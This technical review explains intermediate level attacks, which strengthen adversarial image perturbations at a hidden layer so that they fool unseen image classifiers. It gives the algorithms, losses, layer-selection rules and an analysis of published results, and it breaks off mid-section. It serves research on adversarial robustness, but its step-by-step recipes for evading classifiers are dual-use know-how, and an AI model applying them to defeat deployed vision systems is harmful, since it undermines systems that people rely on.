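# Intermediate level attacks: strengthening an adversarial perturbation at a hidden layer so that it transfers to other image classifiers

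## Background: adversarial images, transfer and hidden layers

An intermediate level attack is a technique for strengthening adversarial images. These are images with changes so slight that a person notices little or nothing, but which lead an image classifier to a wrong label. The attacker starts with an adversarial image that an older attack made against one classifier, measures how it changed the activations of a hidden layer, and searches for a new image that changes them further in roughly the same direction. The new image is usually more likely than the first to fool classifiers the attacker has never inspected. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the technique and its abbreviation, ILA.

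### Adversarial images and the budget

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly to make a classifier err. They call every image that an attack produces adversarial, even if the classifier still labels it correctly. Classifiers misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a specific label the attacker has picked.

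The budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. A digital colour image stores three numbers per pixel, each from 0 to 255, and most of the work on transfer limits the change to each number separately (the ℓ∞ norm). With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and all the values in the image can change by that much at once. Papers that keep the 0–255 scale write the same budget as 8. Kurakin and colleagues used budgets of at most 16 in most of their experiments because changes of that size look like faint noise, if they are visible at all. Some papers also use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, which allows large changes at a few pixels or small changes at many.

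### Source, victim and transfer

The standard attacks need the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the image, and computing it requires the classifier's weights. An attacker without them has a few options. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred methods, distinguish attacks that query the unseen model for its scores, attacks that query it only for its labels, and transfer attacks, which send it no queries at all. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the image on a source model, whose weights are available, and then tries it on the victim model. If the victim errs too, the image has transferred. (Many papers say "surrogate" or "white-box model" for the source, and "target" or "black-box model" for the victim.)

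In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attribute the transfer of adversarial images between models to the models learning similar decision boundaries around a given image, so a change that crosses one model's boundary has a fair chance of crossing another's.

### The baseline attacks

The usual starting point for an intermediate level attack is the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method". It works on the loss J(x, y), which grows as the classifier's probability for the correct label y shrinks. The gradient ∇J gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. Starting from the clean image, x₀ = x, each step computes

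xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) )

The sign operation keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by α. Clipping then brings back any value that differs from the clean image by more than ε or falls outside the 0–255 range. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, or ten steps when ε = 8. With these settings, a value that starts at 120 and whose gradient stays positive reaches 128 after eight steps and stays there for the last two. If the gradient changes sign, the value moves back. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε, which would be the best possible move if the loss were linear in the pixels.

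Five other baselines recur in the literature on intermediate level attacks:

- PGD, or projected gradient descent, takes the same kind of step but starts from a random point within the budget, in the definition that *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, credits to Madry and colleagues.
- MI-FGSM, the method of Dong and colleagues, follows the sign of a running sum of past gradients, so that one odd gradient cannot easily turn the search.
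- DI²-FGSM, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, computes the gradient at each step, with a set probability, on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image.
- C&W, the attack of Carlini and Wagner in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that alters the classification.
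- DeepFool steps repeatedly towards the nearest decision boundary and ends near the closest image that the model labels differently.

### Two ways of reporting a result

Most papers report a success rate, the share of adversarial images that a model misclassifies. Others, including the original ILA paper, report the model's accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. An accuracy of 22% corresponds to an error rate of 78%, but that error rate includes any images the model would have misclassified without the attack. Dong and colleagues and Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting images that the model classifies correctly before the attack.

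Transfer can also be measured over all images or only over those that already fooled the source. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured it both ways on two copies of Inception-v3 that differed only in their random initialization and the order of their training examples. Among images that fooled the first copy, 56% of those from FGSM also fooled the second, against 46% of those from I-FGSM. Over all images, the second copy's error rates were 52% for FGSM and 51% for I-FGSM. The filtered figure makes FGSM look better because FGSM fails on the source more often and the filter discards those failures.

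### Why many steps on one model can backfire

I-FGSM nearly always fools the source model, but it does much worse on other models, where it is often less successful than the cruder FGSM. The table gives success rates in percent, first on the source and then on the victim, at perturbation budgets of 15 or 16 out of 255.

| Study | Source and victim | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
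| Dong and colleagues | Inception-v3, Inception-v4 | 72.3 / 28.2 | 100.0 / 22.8 | 100.0 / 48.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | Inception-v3, Inception-v4 | 64.6 / 23.5 | 99.9 / 14.8 | 99.9 / 36.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50, VGG-16 | 49.2 / 54.6 | 99.6 / 36.5 | 99.9 / 57.9 |

FGSM does not always transfer better than I-FGSM. With Inception-v4 as the source and Inception-v3 as the victim, Dong and colleagues measured success rates of 35.8% for I-FGSM and 32.7% for FGSM. The gap between success on the source and success on the victim is more consistent, and it widens when the victim has a very different design. In tests by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM images from ResNet-50, a convolutional network like those in the table, fooled a vision transformer only 7.5% of the time. A smaller perturbation budget also reduces transfer. In *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*,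 Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) also used ResNet-50 as the source and averaged results over ten victims. I-FGSM's success on the source was 100% at every budget tested, but the victim average fell from 48.35% at 16/255 to 27.46% at 8/255 and 11.70% at 4/255.

Overfitting is the common explanation for why I-FGSM transfers less well than FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues suggested it in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* but had not studied it further. Dong and colleagues developed it by comparing making an adversarial image to training a model, with the source model as the training data and transfer as generalization. FGSM uses only the slope of the loss at the clean image, while I-FGSM recomputes the slope at every step and so follows the finer detail of the source's loss surface, including pockets of misclassification that other models do not share. In Dong and colleagues' experiment on Inception-v3,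 I-FGSM's success on the victim models gradually declined as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) later described this in terms of curvature. It derives that, compared with one large step of the same total length, many small steps put more weight on the directions in which the source model's loss curves most sharply.

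MI-FGSM takes as many steps as I-FGSM and fools the source just as reliably, yet in the first two rows of the table it more than doubles the success rate on the victim. Poor transfer therefore seems to come from the path the search takes rather than from high success on the source, so transfer can be improved without sacrificing that success. Random resizing also helps. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, it raised I-FGSM's success rate on the victim from 14.8% to 35.5%, and combining it with momentum raised the rate to 63.9%. However, according to *The Scissors Effect* (2026), resizing can reduce transfer when the source is a robust model, meaning one trained to resist attacks.

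### Inside the network

Momentum and resizing change how the attacker increases the loss, which is computed at the end of the network. Another approach is to target an earlier layer. A classifier passes an image through a sequence of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called its activations. F_l(x) denotes the activations of layer l when the input is x, and the head is everything above that layer, so the classifier's output is the head applied to F_l(x). Guo and colleagues write g for F_l, h for the head (with the loss included), and a bold h for the activations. Other papers in this line of work swap the roles of g and h.

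Four more symbols cover the methods that follow:

- x is the clean image.
- x′ is the adversarial image that the baseline attack makes from x.
- x″ is the final image, the product of a second search called the refinement stage.
- v is the guide, a direction in the space of layer l's activations. In the original ILA, v = F_l(x′) − F_l(x), the change that the baseline attack caused at that layer.

The corresponding change for the final image, F_l(x″) − F_l(x), is its feature perturbation.

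The case for attacking a hidden layer rests on similarities between networks. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018), an early version of the ILA paper, proposes that networks represent simple features in similar ways up to some layer and diverge after it. If so, an attack on the last layer before they diverge would disturb features that the victim network shares, and would depend less on the source network's own head. This hypothesis suggests which layer to attack, but the attacker still has to choose the direction in which to push the activations.

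### Attacks on hidden layers before ILA

In 2018 Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, pushed them anywhere, so long as it was far. Their attack, TAP, searches within the budget for the image x̃ that maximizes

J(x̃, y) + λ · Σ_l ‖T(F_l(x̃)) − T(F_l(x))‖₂ + η · S(x̃ − x)

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the distance between the activations of the altered and the clean image, summed over the layers, after a transformation T that damps large values. The third, S, favours smooth perturbations, on the reasoning that convolutional layers average out fine-grained ones before they can affect the output. The weights λ and η balance the three. The distance term is included because the gradient of the final loss in a deep network can be tiny by the time it reaches the pixels, and a loss measured at the hidden layers gives the search a stronger signal.

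With Inception-v3 as the source and a budget of 16, TAP cut the accuracy of Inception-v4 from 97.6% to 22.1%, while I-FGSM cut it to 67.7%. With the much shallower VGG16 as the source, TAP was slightly weaker than I-FGSM, leaving the same victim at 28.1% accuracy against 24.5%. Zhou and colleagues note that VGG16's gradients are already several orders of magnitude larger, which fits their explanation of why the distance term helps.

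*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a targeted attack on hidden activations. To make a picture of a dog pass for a plane, the attacker takes a picture of a plane and alters the dog picture to minimize the distance between the two sets of activations at one chosen layer, using sign steps with momentum. The attack does not use the final classification loss. The method assumes that the source and victim networks have learned similar features and that the classes lie in similar directions from one another in both networks. Otherwise, a change that moves the activations towards "plane" in the source would not do so in the victim.

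On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the attack raised ResNet-50's error rate to 91.42%, which is no better than guessing. The source model was DenseNet-121, and the budget was 0.07 on a 0–1 scale (about 18/255). The best baseline's error rate was 7.4 percentage points lower. The attack's success rate at hitting the chosen class was 32.6 percentage points higher than that of a targeted version of MI-FGSM. A follow-up, *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), replaced the single target picture with a learned distribution of each class's features.

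Huang and colleagues took the direction v from x′, the result of an attack that had already run. *Exploring Transferable and Robust Adversarial Perturbation Generation* (2021) makes the same distinction, between methods that directly enlarge the feature distance and two-phase methods whose first phase supplies a direction. TAP rewards movement in any direction, and the attack of Inkawhich and colleagues needs an image of another class to move towards, while ILA needs only x′. Even an overfitted x′ transfers far better than random noise, so Huang and colleagues treat the change it causes at layer l as a usable direction, if not the best one available. The refinement stage then starts again from the clean image x, with the full perturbation budget, and looks for an x″ whose feature perturbation extends as far as possible along v.

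## The original method: maximizing the projection onto the baseline's feature perturbation

### The search, step by step

Huang and colleagues presented ILA at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2019. The attacker needs the clean image, a baseline attack, the weights of the source model and a choice of layer l. The attack runs as follows:

1. Run the baseline, for example ten steps of I-FGSM, to turn x into x′.
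2. Feed x and x′ to the source model and compute the guide, v = F_l(x′) − F_l(x).
3. Set x″ = x.
4. Compute the gradient, with respect to the pixels of x″, of the dot product v · (F_l(x″) − F_l(x)), and move each pixel value one small step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. Clip the result as in I-FGSM.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 a fixed number of times (ten in the main experiments) and return x″.

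In the style of the I-FGSM formula, with β for the step size, one round of steps 4 and 5 is

x″ₜ₊₁ = Clip( x″ₜ + β · sign(∇[v · (F_l(x″ₜ) − F_l(x))]) )

The dot product multiplies each component of one vector by the matching component of the other and adds up the results. Dividing it by the length of v gives the projection onto v. Since v is fixed during the search, the image with the largest dot product also has the largest projection. Huang and colleagues minimize the negative dot product, which they call the projection loss, and call the attack that uses it ILAP.

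Let D be the matrix of derivatives of layer l's activations with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient in I-FGSM is Dᵀ times the gradient of the classification loss with respect to those activations. This second factor comes from the head and changes at every step. ILA backpropagates through the lower layers in the same way but replaces the second factor with the fixed vector v, so its gradient is Dᵀv. The correct label therefore affects x″ only through x′.

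Huang and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning an adversarial example, and the abstract of *ILA-DA*, a later extension of the method, uses the same word. The word is loose here, because the search uses x′ only to compute v and carries none of its pixels over into x″. It fits the 2018 version, *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, better, because the second search there started from x′. That search also followed the plain gradient instead of its sign. The official code for the 2019 paper, *Intermediate Level Attack*, starts from x, as the published algorithm does.

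### Why the projection

Huang and colleagues argue for this objective from three premises. The baseline's direction is probably not the best one for transfer, but it is a reasonable hint. A larger perturbation generally has more effect than a smaller one. The budget limits the perturbation's size in the image, but the perturbation can still grow at a hidden layer without becoming more visible. They conclude that the attacker should give up some fidelity to the baseline's direction to gain size at a hidden layer, but not too much, since random noise has little effect even when it is large. They propose the projection as a natural way to balance direction and size.

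The balance is easiest to see when the dot product is split into factors. With Δ for the feature perturbation of x″ and θ for the angle between Δ and the guide,

v · Δ = ‖v‖ × ‖Δ‖ × cos θ

The first factor is fixed, so the search can raise the score by making Δ longer or by turning it towards the guide. A feature perturbation 60 degrees away from the guide (a cosine of 0.5) has the same score as one half as long that points in the guide's direction.

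Suppose the layer had only two activations and the baseline changed them by v = (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Consider two candidates for Δ:

- (3.9, 5.2) points exactly along the guide and is 30% longer. Its cosine is 1 and its score is 3 × 3.9 + 4 × 5.2 = 32.5.
- (9, 2) points about 41 degrees away from the guide, with a cosine of 0.76, but its length is 9.2. Its score is 3 × 9 + 4 × 2 = 35.

The second candidate scores higher than the first, although it deviates from the guide's direction. A third candidate, (8, −6), is the longest of the three, with length 10, but it is at right angles to the guide and scores 24 − 24 = 0. If we ignore its damping of large values, TAP's distance term would rank the third candidate highest, because it measures only how far the activations move.

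The projection loss doesn't reward a feature perturbation orthogonal to the baseline's, but it allows a large deviation from the baseline's direction if the perturbation is large enough to compensate. Huang and colleagues intended this, but later work on perturbation decay treats it as a weakness.

### How well the premises hold

Baseline images transfer to other networks, so their direction is a usable guide. I-FGSM images made on ResNet18, for example, cut the accuracy of SENet18 from 94.6% to 44.4%. To gauge how good the guide is, Huang and colleagues made adversarial images against all four of their CIFAR-10 networks at once, as an estimate of the direction that would fool the most networks. They then compared the effects of these images and of I-FGSM images on the hidden layers of ResNet18. In their plot, the cosine between the two runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, or angles of roughly 78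 to 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero, so the two directions do agree, but only roughly. Some of this agreement is expected, because ResNet18 was one of the four networks. ILA transferred better when they used the four-network images as the guide, which suggests that the quality of the guide matters, although an attacker without access to the victim networks could not make these images.

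There is good evidence that larger perturbations of the image are more effective, but less evidence that this holds at hidden layers. In tests by Guo and colleagues, I-FGSM's average success on victims roughly quadrupled when the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. The first version of the ILA paper supported its premise with this kind of observation, in a footnote about attacks with a larger ε. The current version extends the footnote to perturbations at any layer, but without an experiment that varies size alone. The extension seems plausible but does not necessarily follow, since activations can also grow in directions that barely affect the head's output. Guo and colleagues later examined the link between size and transfer directly.

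The claim about limits is right in substance. Two images that both use the whole pixel budget can change a hidden layer by very different amounts, so a second search may be able to increase the change. If layer l were the image itself, the search could gain almost nothing, because the best x″ would take every pixel value that x′ had moved and push it the same way to the edge of the budget. But feature perturbations are also limited, since the images within the budget form a bounded set and one of them produces the largest feature perturbation that the attacker can reach. The possible gain depends on how far the baseline falls below that maximum. Huang and colleagues measured this by dividing the length of the final feature perturbation by the length of the baseline's. For ResNet18 the plotted ratios lie between about 1 and 2.2, so the refined image moves the activations up to about twice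 as far as x′ did.

Some of that growth may come from larger changes to the pixels, which would be expected to enlarge the feature perturbation even if the second search were no better than the first. In *Intermediate Level Attack*, CIFAR-10 pixel values run from −1 to 1, the budget is 0.03 and the I-FGSM step is 0.002. Ten steps can move a value by at most 0.02, so x′ leaves at least a third of the budget unused. The refinement stage takes steps of 0.006 and can reach the limit in five.

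Unused budget is unlikely to explain the better transfer, though. Huang and colleagues also ran I-FGSM for 20 steps with step sizes of up to 0.02, which is ten times the usual size and more than enough to fill the budget. On a sample of 1,600 images, SENet18's accuracy stayed between 44.9% and 47.2% across all step sizes, and the usual step size gave the lowest accuracy.

### The flexible loss

The projection loss fixes the exchange rate between size and direction. Huang and colleagues also propose a version, ILAF, in which the attacker sets the rate with a weight α. ILAF maximizes

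α · ‖Δ‖ / ‖v‖ + (Δ / ‖Δ‖) · (v / ‖v‖)

The first term is the size of the feature perturbation relative to the guide, and the second is the cosine of the angle between them. The 2018 version used only this loss, and the projection loss replaced it as the default in 2019.

Huang and colleagues write that the two losses optimize roughly the same thing, which is true for moderate α but not for large α. The dot product multiplies size by cosine, so a movement perpendicular to v scores zero however large it is. ILAF adds the two, and because a cosine cannot exceed 1, a large enough size can outweigh it. The table scores the three candidates from the example, again with v = (3, 4).

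| Feature perturbation | Dot product with v | ILAF, α = 0.3 | ILAF, α = 3 | ILAF, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.9, 5.2), along the guide | 32.5 | **1.39** | 4.90 | 7.50 |
| (9, 2), 41 degrees off | **35** | 1.31 | **6.29** | 9.98 |
| (8, −6), at right angles | 0 | 0.60 | 6.00 | **10.00** |

With a small α, the candidate that follows the guide scores better, but with α = 5 the sideways one scores slightly better. At α = 5, a perturbation at a right angle to the guide scores the same as one straight along it if it is longer by a fifth of the guide's length. The 2018 version used α = 3 with I-FGSM and α = 5 with the momentum variant of I-FGSM. In a real network, the search may end far from such a sideways perturbation, because it takes only a few steps and the pixel budget rules out some feature perturbations.

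The cosine is also undefined at the start of the 2019 algorithm, because x″ equals x and Δ is therefore zero. The 2018 version avoided this by starting from x′, where the cosine is 1. The code in *Intermediate Level Attack* leaves out the division by ‖Δ‖ when Δ is zero. The first step of ILAF is then the same as a step on the projection loss, and the two searches differ from the second step on.

The same code joins the activations of a whole batch of images into one vector before it computes either loss. This is harmless for the projection loss, because the dot product is a sum over the images and the sign operation removes any common scale. For ILAF, the vector lengths are computed over the entire batch, so each adversarial image depends somewhat on the other images in its batch.

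ILAF's extra flexibility helped only slightly. With ResNet18 as the source, the best ILAF setting lowered DenseNet121's accuracy to 26.6%, compared with 27.7% for the best projection result. On SENet18 the figures were 26.3% and 27.5%, and on GoogLeNet 34.7% and 35.8%. Even these differences probably overstate what an attacker would gain, because the best α differed for each model and took substantial tuning to find. Huang and colleagues recommend the projection loss because it works without such tuning.

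### The main test on CIFAR-10

For the main comparison, Huang and colleagues trained ResNet18, SENet18, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10. They gave each method 20 gradient steps, which ILA split into ten baseline steps to make x′ and ten refinement steps to make x″. The perturbation budget was 0.015 on a 0–1 scale, or just under 4 out of 255, which is small for this literature.

The table gives accuracy after the attack, in percent. ResNet18 was the source model, and the results cover all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

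| Model | No attack | I-FGSM, 20 steps | 2018 version, 10 + 10 | 2019 version, 10 + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 94.6 | 44.4 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 95.6 | 45.8 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 94.9 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| ResNet18 (source) | 94.8 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

The refined images lowered the three victims' accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points more than the I-FGSM images did. They were slightly less effective against the source, as one would expect if the last ten steps of I-FGSM mostly exploit details of ResNet18 that the other networks do not share. The improvement held when each of the other networks was used as the source. Across all twelve pairs of source and victim, accuracy fell by a further 11.0 to 22.8 points. Huang and colleagues chose the layer for each source by a rule that did not use the victims.

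The two versions of ILA differ in their starting point, their loss and their use of the sign, yet with ResNet18 as the source their results are within 0.3 points of each other on every victim. The gain probably comes from what they share, a second search at a middle layer with the baseline's feature perturbation as a reference, and the exact formula probably matters less, though the effects of the three differences could also have cancelled out. With SENet18 as the source, the 2019 version did better by 2.3 to 2.6 points.

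The tables do not list results for the ten-step image x′ by itself, so they show how ILA compares with a longer run of the baseline but not how much the refinement stage improved x′. The code lists a single trained copy of each network, and the paper reports no spread across retrained copies. A difference of about a point, like the one between ILAF and the projection loss, could therefore well be noise, though a difference of 17 points is much less likely to be.

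### TAP and DI²-FGSM as baselines

I-FGSM was already known to transfer poorly, so a fairer test of ILA starts from attacks designed to transfer. Huang and colleagues chose TAP, which enlarges the feature distance at many layers, and DI²-FGSM, which resizes the image at random. They compared 20 steps of each attack with 10 steps of the same attack followed by 10 steps of ILA refinement.

On CIFAR-10, with ResNet18 as the source, refining TAP's images lowered the remaining accuracy from 31.6% to 28.4% on SENet18, from 32.7% to 28.5% on DenseNet121 and from 41.6% to 36.8% on GoogLeNet. The gains over all twelve pairs were between 3.2 and 8.4 points, much less than with I-FGSM. Before refinement, TAP beat I-FGSM by 13 to 17 points on these victims. After refinement, the two sets of images were about equally strong, and with ResNet18 as the source, those that began with I-FGSM were slightly stronger.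 So a baseline that transfers better does not necessarily provide a better direction at layer l.

The ImageNet test used Inception-v3 as the source, 5,000 randomly chosen images and a budget of 0.06, or about 15 out of 255. The table again shows remaining accuracy in percent.

| Victim | TAP | TAP, then ILA | DI²-FGSM | DI²-FGSM, then ILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 21.5 | 16.3 | 50.2 | 26.7 |
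| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.0 | 21.7 | 54.6 | 29.3 |

These are the corrected figures. Earlier versions of the paper contained ImageNet results with a mistake in how the pixel values were normalized.

The refinement stage roughly halved the accuracy left by DI²-FGSM and took a further four to five points off the accuracy left by TAP. Both comparisons probably favour ILA somewhat. Its layer is labelled optimal in the column headings, which in the paper's other tables means the layer that did best on the victim models, and a real attacker could not choose it that way. The code for TAP was not public, so Huang and colleagues wrote their own version. It left Inception-v4 with 21.5% accuracy, close to the 22.1% that Zhou and colleagues reported, but Zhou and colleagues started from images that Inception-v4 nearly always classified correctly. Huang and colleagues' random sample includes more images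 that the model gets wrong without an attack, so their version of TAP may be a little weaker than the original.

The comparison with DI²-FGSM left out its stronger variant, which adds momentum. Refinement reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 26.7%, whereas that variant's success rate implies an accuracy of about 36%. But the two experiments used different images, and Xie and colleagues counted only images that the model had originally classified correctly. Refinement's advantage over the best version of the attack was therefore smaller than the table suggests, and may have been slight.

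Huang and colleagues also tested ILA on 50,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet18 as the source and DenseNet121, SqueezeNet and AlexNet as victims, and found that it improved on I-FGSM and its momentum variant. *Intermediate Level Attack* shows one selected example, a photo of a polar bear. The I-FGSM image made on ResNet18 fools only SqueezeNet, which labels it a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog. The refined image fools all three victims, and DenseNet121 and AlexNet label it a kuvasz, another large white dog. All the networks in these 2019 experiments were convolutional, so the experiments don't show how well ILA images transfer to vision transformers.

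## Which layer to use, and the explanation offered for the middle ones

The main setting an attacker must choose in ILA is the layer l, and a poor choice can cancel the benefit of the refinement stage. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* reports the results of attacking each major layer of four CIFAR-10 networks in turn. The table gives accuracy after the attack, in percent, with ResNet18 as the source. Layer numbers start at 0, and ResNet18's four main stages are layers 2 to 5.

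| Layer attacked | ResNet18 (source), I-FGSM guide | SENet18, I-FGSM guide | SENet18, momentum guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first convolution | 12.3 | 34.7 | 38.3 |
| 1, batch normalization | 12.6 | 36.5 | 39.4 |
| 2, first stage | 15.4 | 42.6 | 43.3 |
| 3, second stage | 12.7 | 34.7 | 37.4 |
| 4, third stage | 7.4 | **27.4** | **30.1** |
| 5, fourth stage | 5.5 | 42.4 | 40.1 |
| 6, final linear layer | 6.0 | 43.4 | 41.6 |
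| Baseline alone, 20 steps | 3.3 | 44.4 | 33.8 |

With an I-FGSM guide, refinement at every layer lowered SENet18's accuracy more than 20 steps of I-FGSM did, by margins ranging from 1 point at layer 6 to 17 points at layer 4. Against the stronger momentum baseline, only refinement at layer 4 helped. Refinement at any other layer left SENet18 3.6 to 9.5 points more accurate than the baseline did.

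The best layer hardly depended on the victim model. When the source was ResNet18, SENet18 or DenseNet121, it was at the end of the third of four stages, so "middle" here means rather late in the network. But for Inception-v3 on ImageNet, the layer that Huang and colleagues label optimal is a convolution before the network's first Inception block.

### The last-peak rule

Huang and colleagues choose the layer by the ratio between the lengths of the refined and the baseline feature perturbations, which they call the disturbance value:

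‖F_l(x″) − F_l(x)‖ / ‖F_l(x′) − F_l(x)‖

The attacker runs ILA once for each candidate layer. For each run, the attacker computes the ratio at every layer of the source model and plots the values as a curve, which usually peaks at the layer that the run targeted. The attacker then chooses the latest target layer whose curve still has a peak.

ResNet18 has one curve for each of its seven candidate layers. The last curve with a peak comes from the attack on layer 4, which was also the best layer to use against all three victim models. The procedure needs only the source model, but Huang and colleagues don't define a peak numerically, so the attacker has to judge it from the graph.

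With I-FGSM as the baseline, the rule selected the best layer for nine of the twelve source-victim pairs. The three misses all had GoogLeNet as the source. In those cases the rule selected layer 9, but layer 3 lowered the victims' accuracy by a further 0.6 to 1.3 points.

The numbering of the layers may explain why two so far apart do almost equally well. In the 2018 sweep with ResNet18 as the victim, attacks on layers 2, 3 and 4 of GoogLeNet left accuracies of 58.3%, 34.3% and 44.4%, so layer 3 is out of line with its neighbours. Its result is much closer to those for layers 8 and 9, which left 34.5% and 35.2%. Layer 3 is a max-pooling layer, and the public CIFAR-10 code for GoogLeNet uses the same pooling module twice, after layer 2 and after layer 8. If the attack recorded the module's second output, "layer 3" is actually just before layer 9, and the rule missed by one step.

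The largest gap in the tables between the rule's layer and the best layer occurred with C&W as the baseline, GoogLeNet as the source and DenseNet121 as the victim. The victim's accuracy was 58.3% with the rule's layer and 51.0% with the best layer. But the sample was probably only 96 images, because every C&W figure in that table corresponds to a whole number of images out of 96. The difference would then be seven images.

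In the supplement to their paper, Inkawhich and colleagues describe another way to choose a layer without access to the victim. They first look for layers where the classes are well separated. Among these, they prefer layers where their attack moves an image far in a two-dimensional projection but changes its pixels little. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they chose layer 17 of DenseNet-121 this way. Their attack at that layer raised the average error rate of five victims by 9.16 points more than a targeted version of MI-FGSM did. They did not try all the layers, so they could not tell whether layer 17 was the best, and they say there is no hard rule for finding the best layer.

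They also suggest the simpler method of testing the layers on a second network that the attacker owns. This should work if the best layer depends mainly on the source. An attack on multimodal language models, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), uses several source encoders and selects intermediate layers by how consistent their gradients are across the encoders.

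### The three-factor explanation

The 2018 version justified the rule by treating the attacker's change as noise. On this account, a peak marks a layer that the attacker can change a lot, but later layers will dampen the change because it is "roughly random noise", so it is best to add it late. This fits poorly with a method that depends on a guide, because the direction of the change wouldn't matter if it were noise. In 2019 Huang and colleagues offered a different explanation, based on decision boundaries.

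It starts from an ideal. Let M be a large set of different networks. Among the images within the budget, let x* be the one that changes the labels given by the most networks in M:

x* = argmax Σ_m 1[m(x̃) ≠ m(x)], over all x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε

The Best Transfer Direction is the direction from x to x*, that is, (x* − x) / ‖x* − x‖. Huang and colleagues then argue that three things change as the attacker moves to later layers:

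- The feature perturbation of I-FGSM comes closer to that of the Best Transfer Direction, which makes it a better guide.
- Fewer nonlinear operations remain in the head, so ILA's linear objective approximates the decision boundary more accurately.
- In the last layers, the source's boundary becomes more linear than the boundary on which most networks agree, so an objective that suits the source no longer suits the victims.

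Transfer rises with depth until the mismatch with other networks outweighs the two improvements, and then it falls. On the source model itself, only the linearity of the head should matter, so attacks on later layers should fool the source more reliably. The first column of the table roughly shows this pattern.

The explanation also accounts for the peaks. If refinement can greatly enlarge the feature perturbation at a layer, the linear objective there must differ from the source model's real decision boundary, because otherwise I-FGSM would already have found the larger perturbation. The last peak is therefore the latest layer where refinement can still enlarge the perturbation substantially.

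The predicted curve for the victims rises once and then falls, but in the 2018 sweeps, attacks from all four sources became weaker just after layer 0 before they became stronger. With DenseNet121 as the source, ResNet18 kept 37.6% accuracy after an attack on layer 0 and 54.7% after one on layer 1, and the attack did not do better than at layer 0 until layer 5. None of the three factors predicts this initial weakening. The sweeps used the older loss, but the pattern is too large and too regular to dismiss as noise.

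### Testing the guide's angle

Huang and colleagues estimated the Best Transfer Direction from what they call "multi-fool" images, which they made against all four of their CIFAR-10 networks at once. The angle between the feature perturbations of these images and those of I-FGSM images was smaller at deeper layers.

Some of the decrease in angle in the late layers would happen even if the guide did not become any better for transfer, because any two successful attacks on the same network must both lower the score of the correct class near the output. Suppose that one attack moves a unit of score from the correct class to "cat" and another moves a unit from the correct class to "truck". The two changes have a cosine of 1/2, or an angle of 60 degrees, although all they share is the drop in the correct class's score. If both attacks move the unit to "cat", the angle is zero.

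Huang and colleagues then replaced the I-FGSM guide with the multi-fool guide. This improved ILA's transfer a lot at the early layers and only slightly at the late ones. They expected this pattern because the I-FGSM guide was furthest from the multi-fool direction in the early layers.

The four networks used to make the multi-fool images, however, include the victims on which Huang and colleagues measured transfer. An early layer has done little processing, so a guide there retains most of the detail of its original image, and ILA's result will resemble that image. With a multi-fool guide, the attacker is therefore roughly reproducing an image already optimized against the victims. Late layers keep less of this detail, so the advantage shrinks. The experiment would produce the same pattern whether or not the angle limits ILA in the early layers. A multi-fool guide built from networks outside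 the test would have separated the two possibilities.

The FGSM results are better evidence that the guide matters more in the middle layers. When Huang and colleagues used one-step FGSM images made on ResNet18 as the guide, no layer worked better than the final one against SENet18, which kept 42.6% accuracy. With an I-FGSM guide, attacking at layer 4 reduced SENet18's accuracy to 27.5%. The two guides seem about equally good at the final layer, layer 6, where an I-FGSM guide left 43.4% accuracy in the 2018 sweep. So with the weaker guide, SENet18 keeps at least 15 percentage points more accuracy at layer 4 but about the same at layer 6, and the best layer depends on the guide as well as the network.

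### Testing the linearity of the head

ILA gives the same score to all feature perturbations that have the same dot product with v. In effect, it replaces the curved decision boundary with a flat one perpendicular to v. If the head is linear, the real boundary between the correct class y and another class k is also flat, and perpendicular to w_k − w_y, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Even then, ILA's approximation is good only if the guide v points roughly along w_k − w_y, which depth alone does not guarantee.

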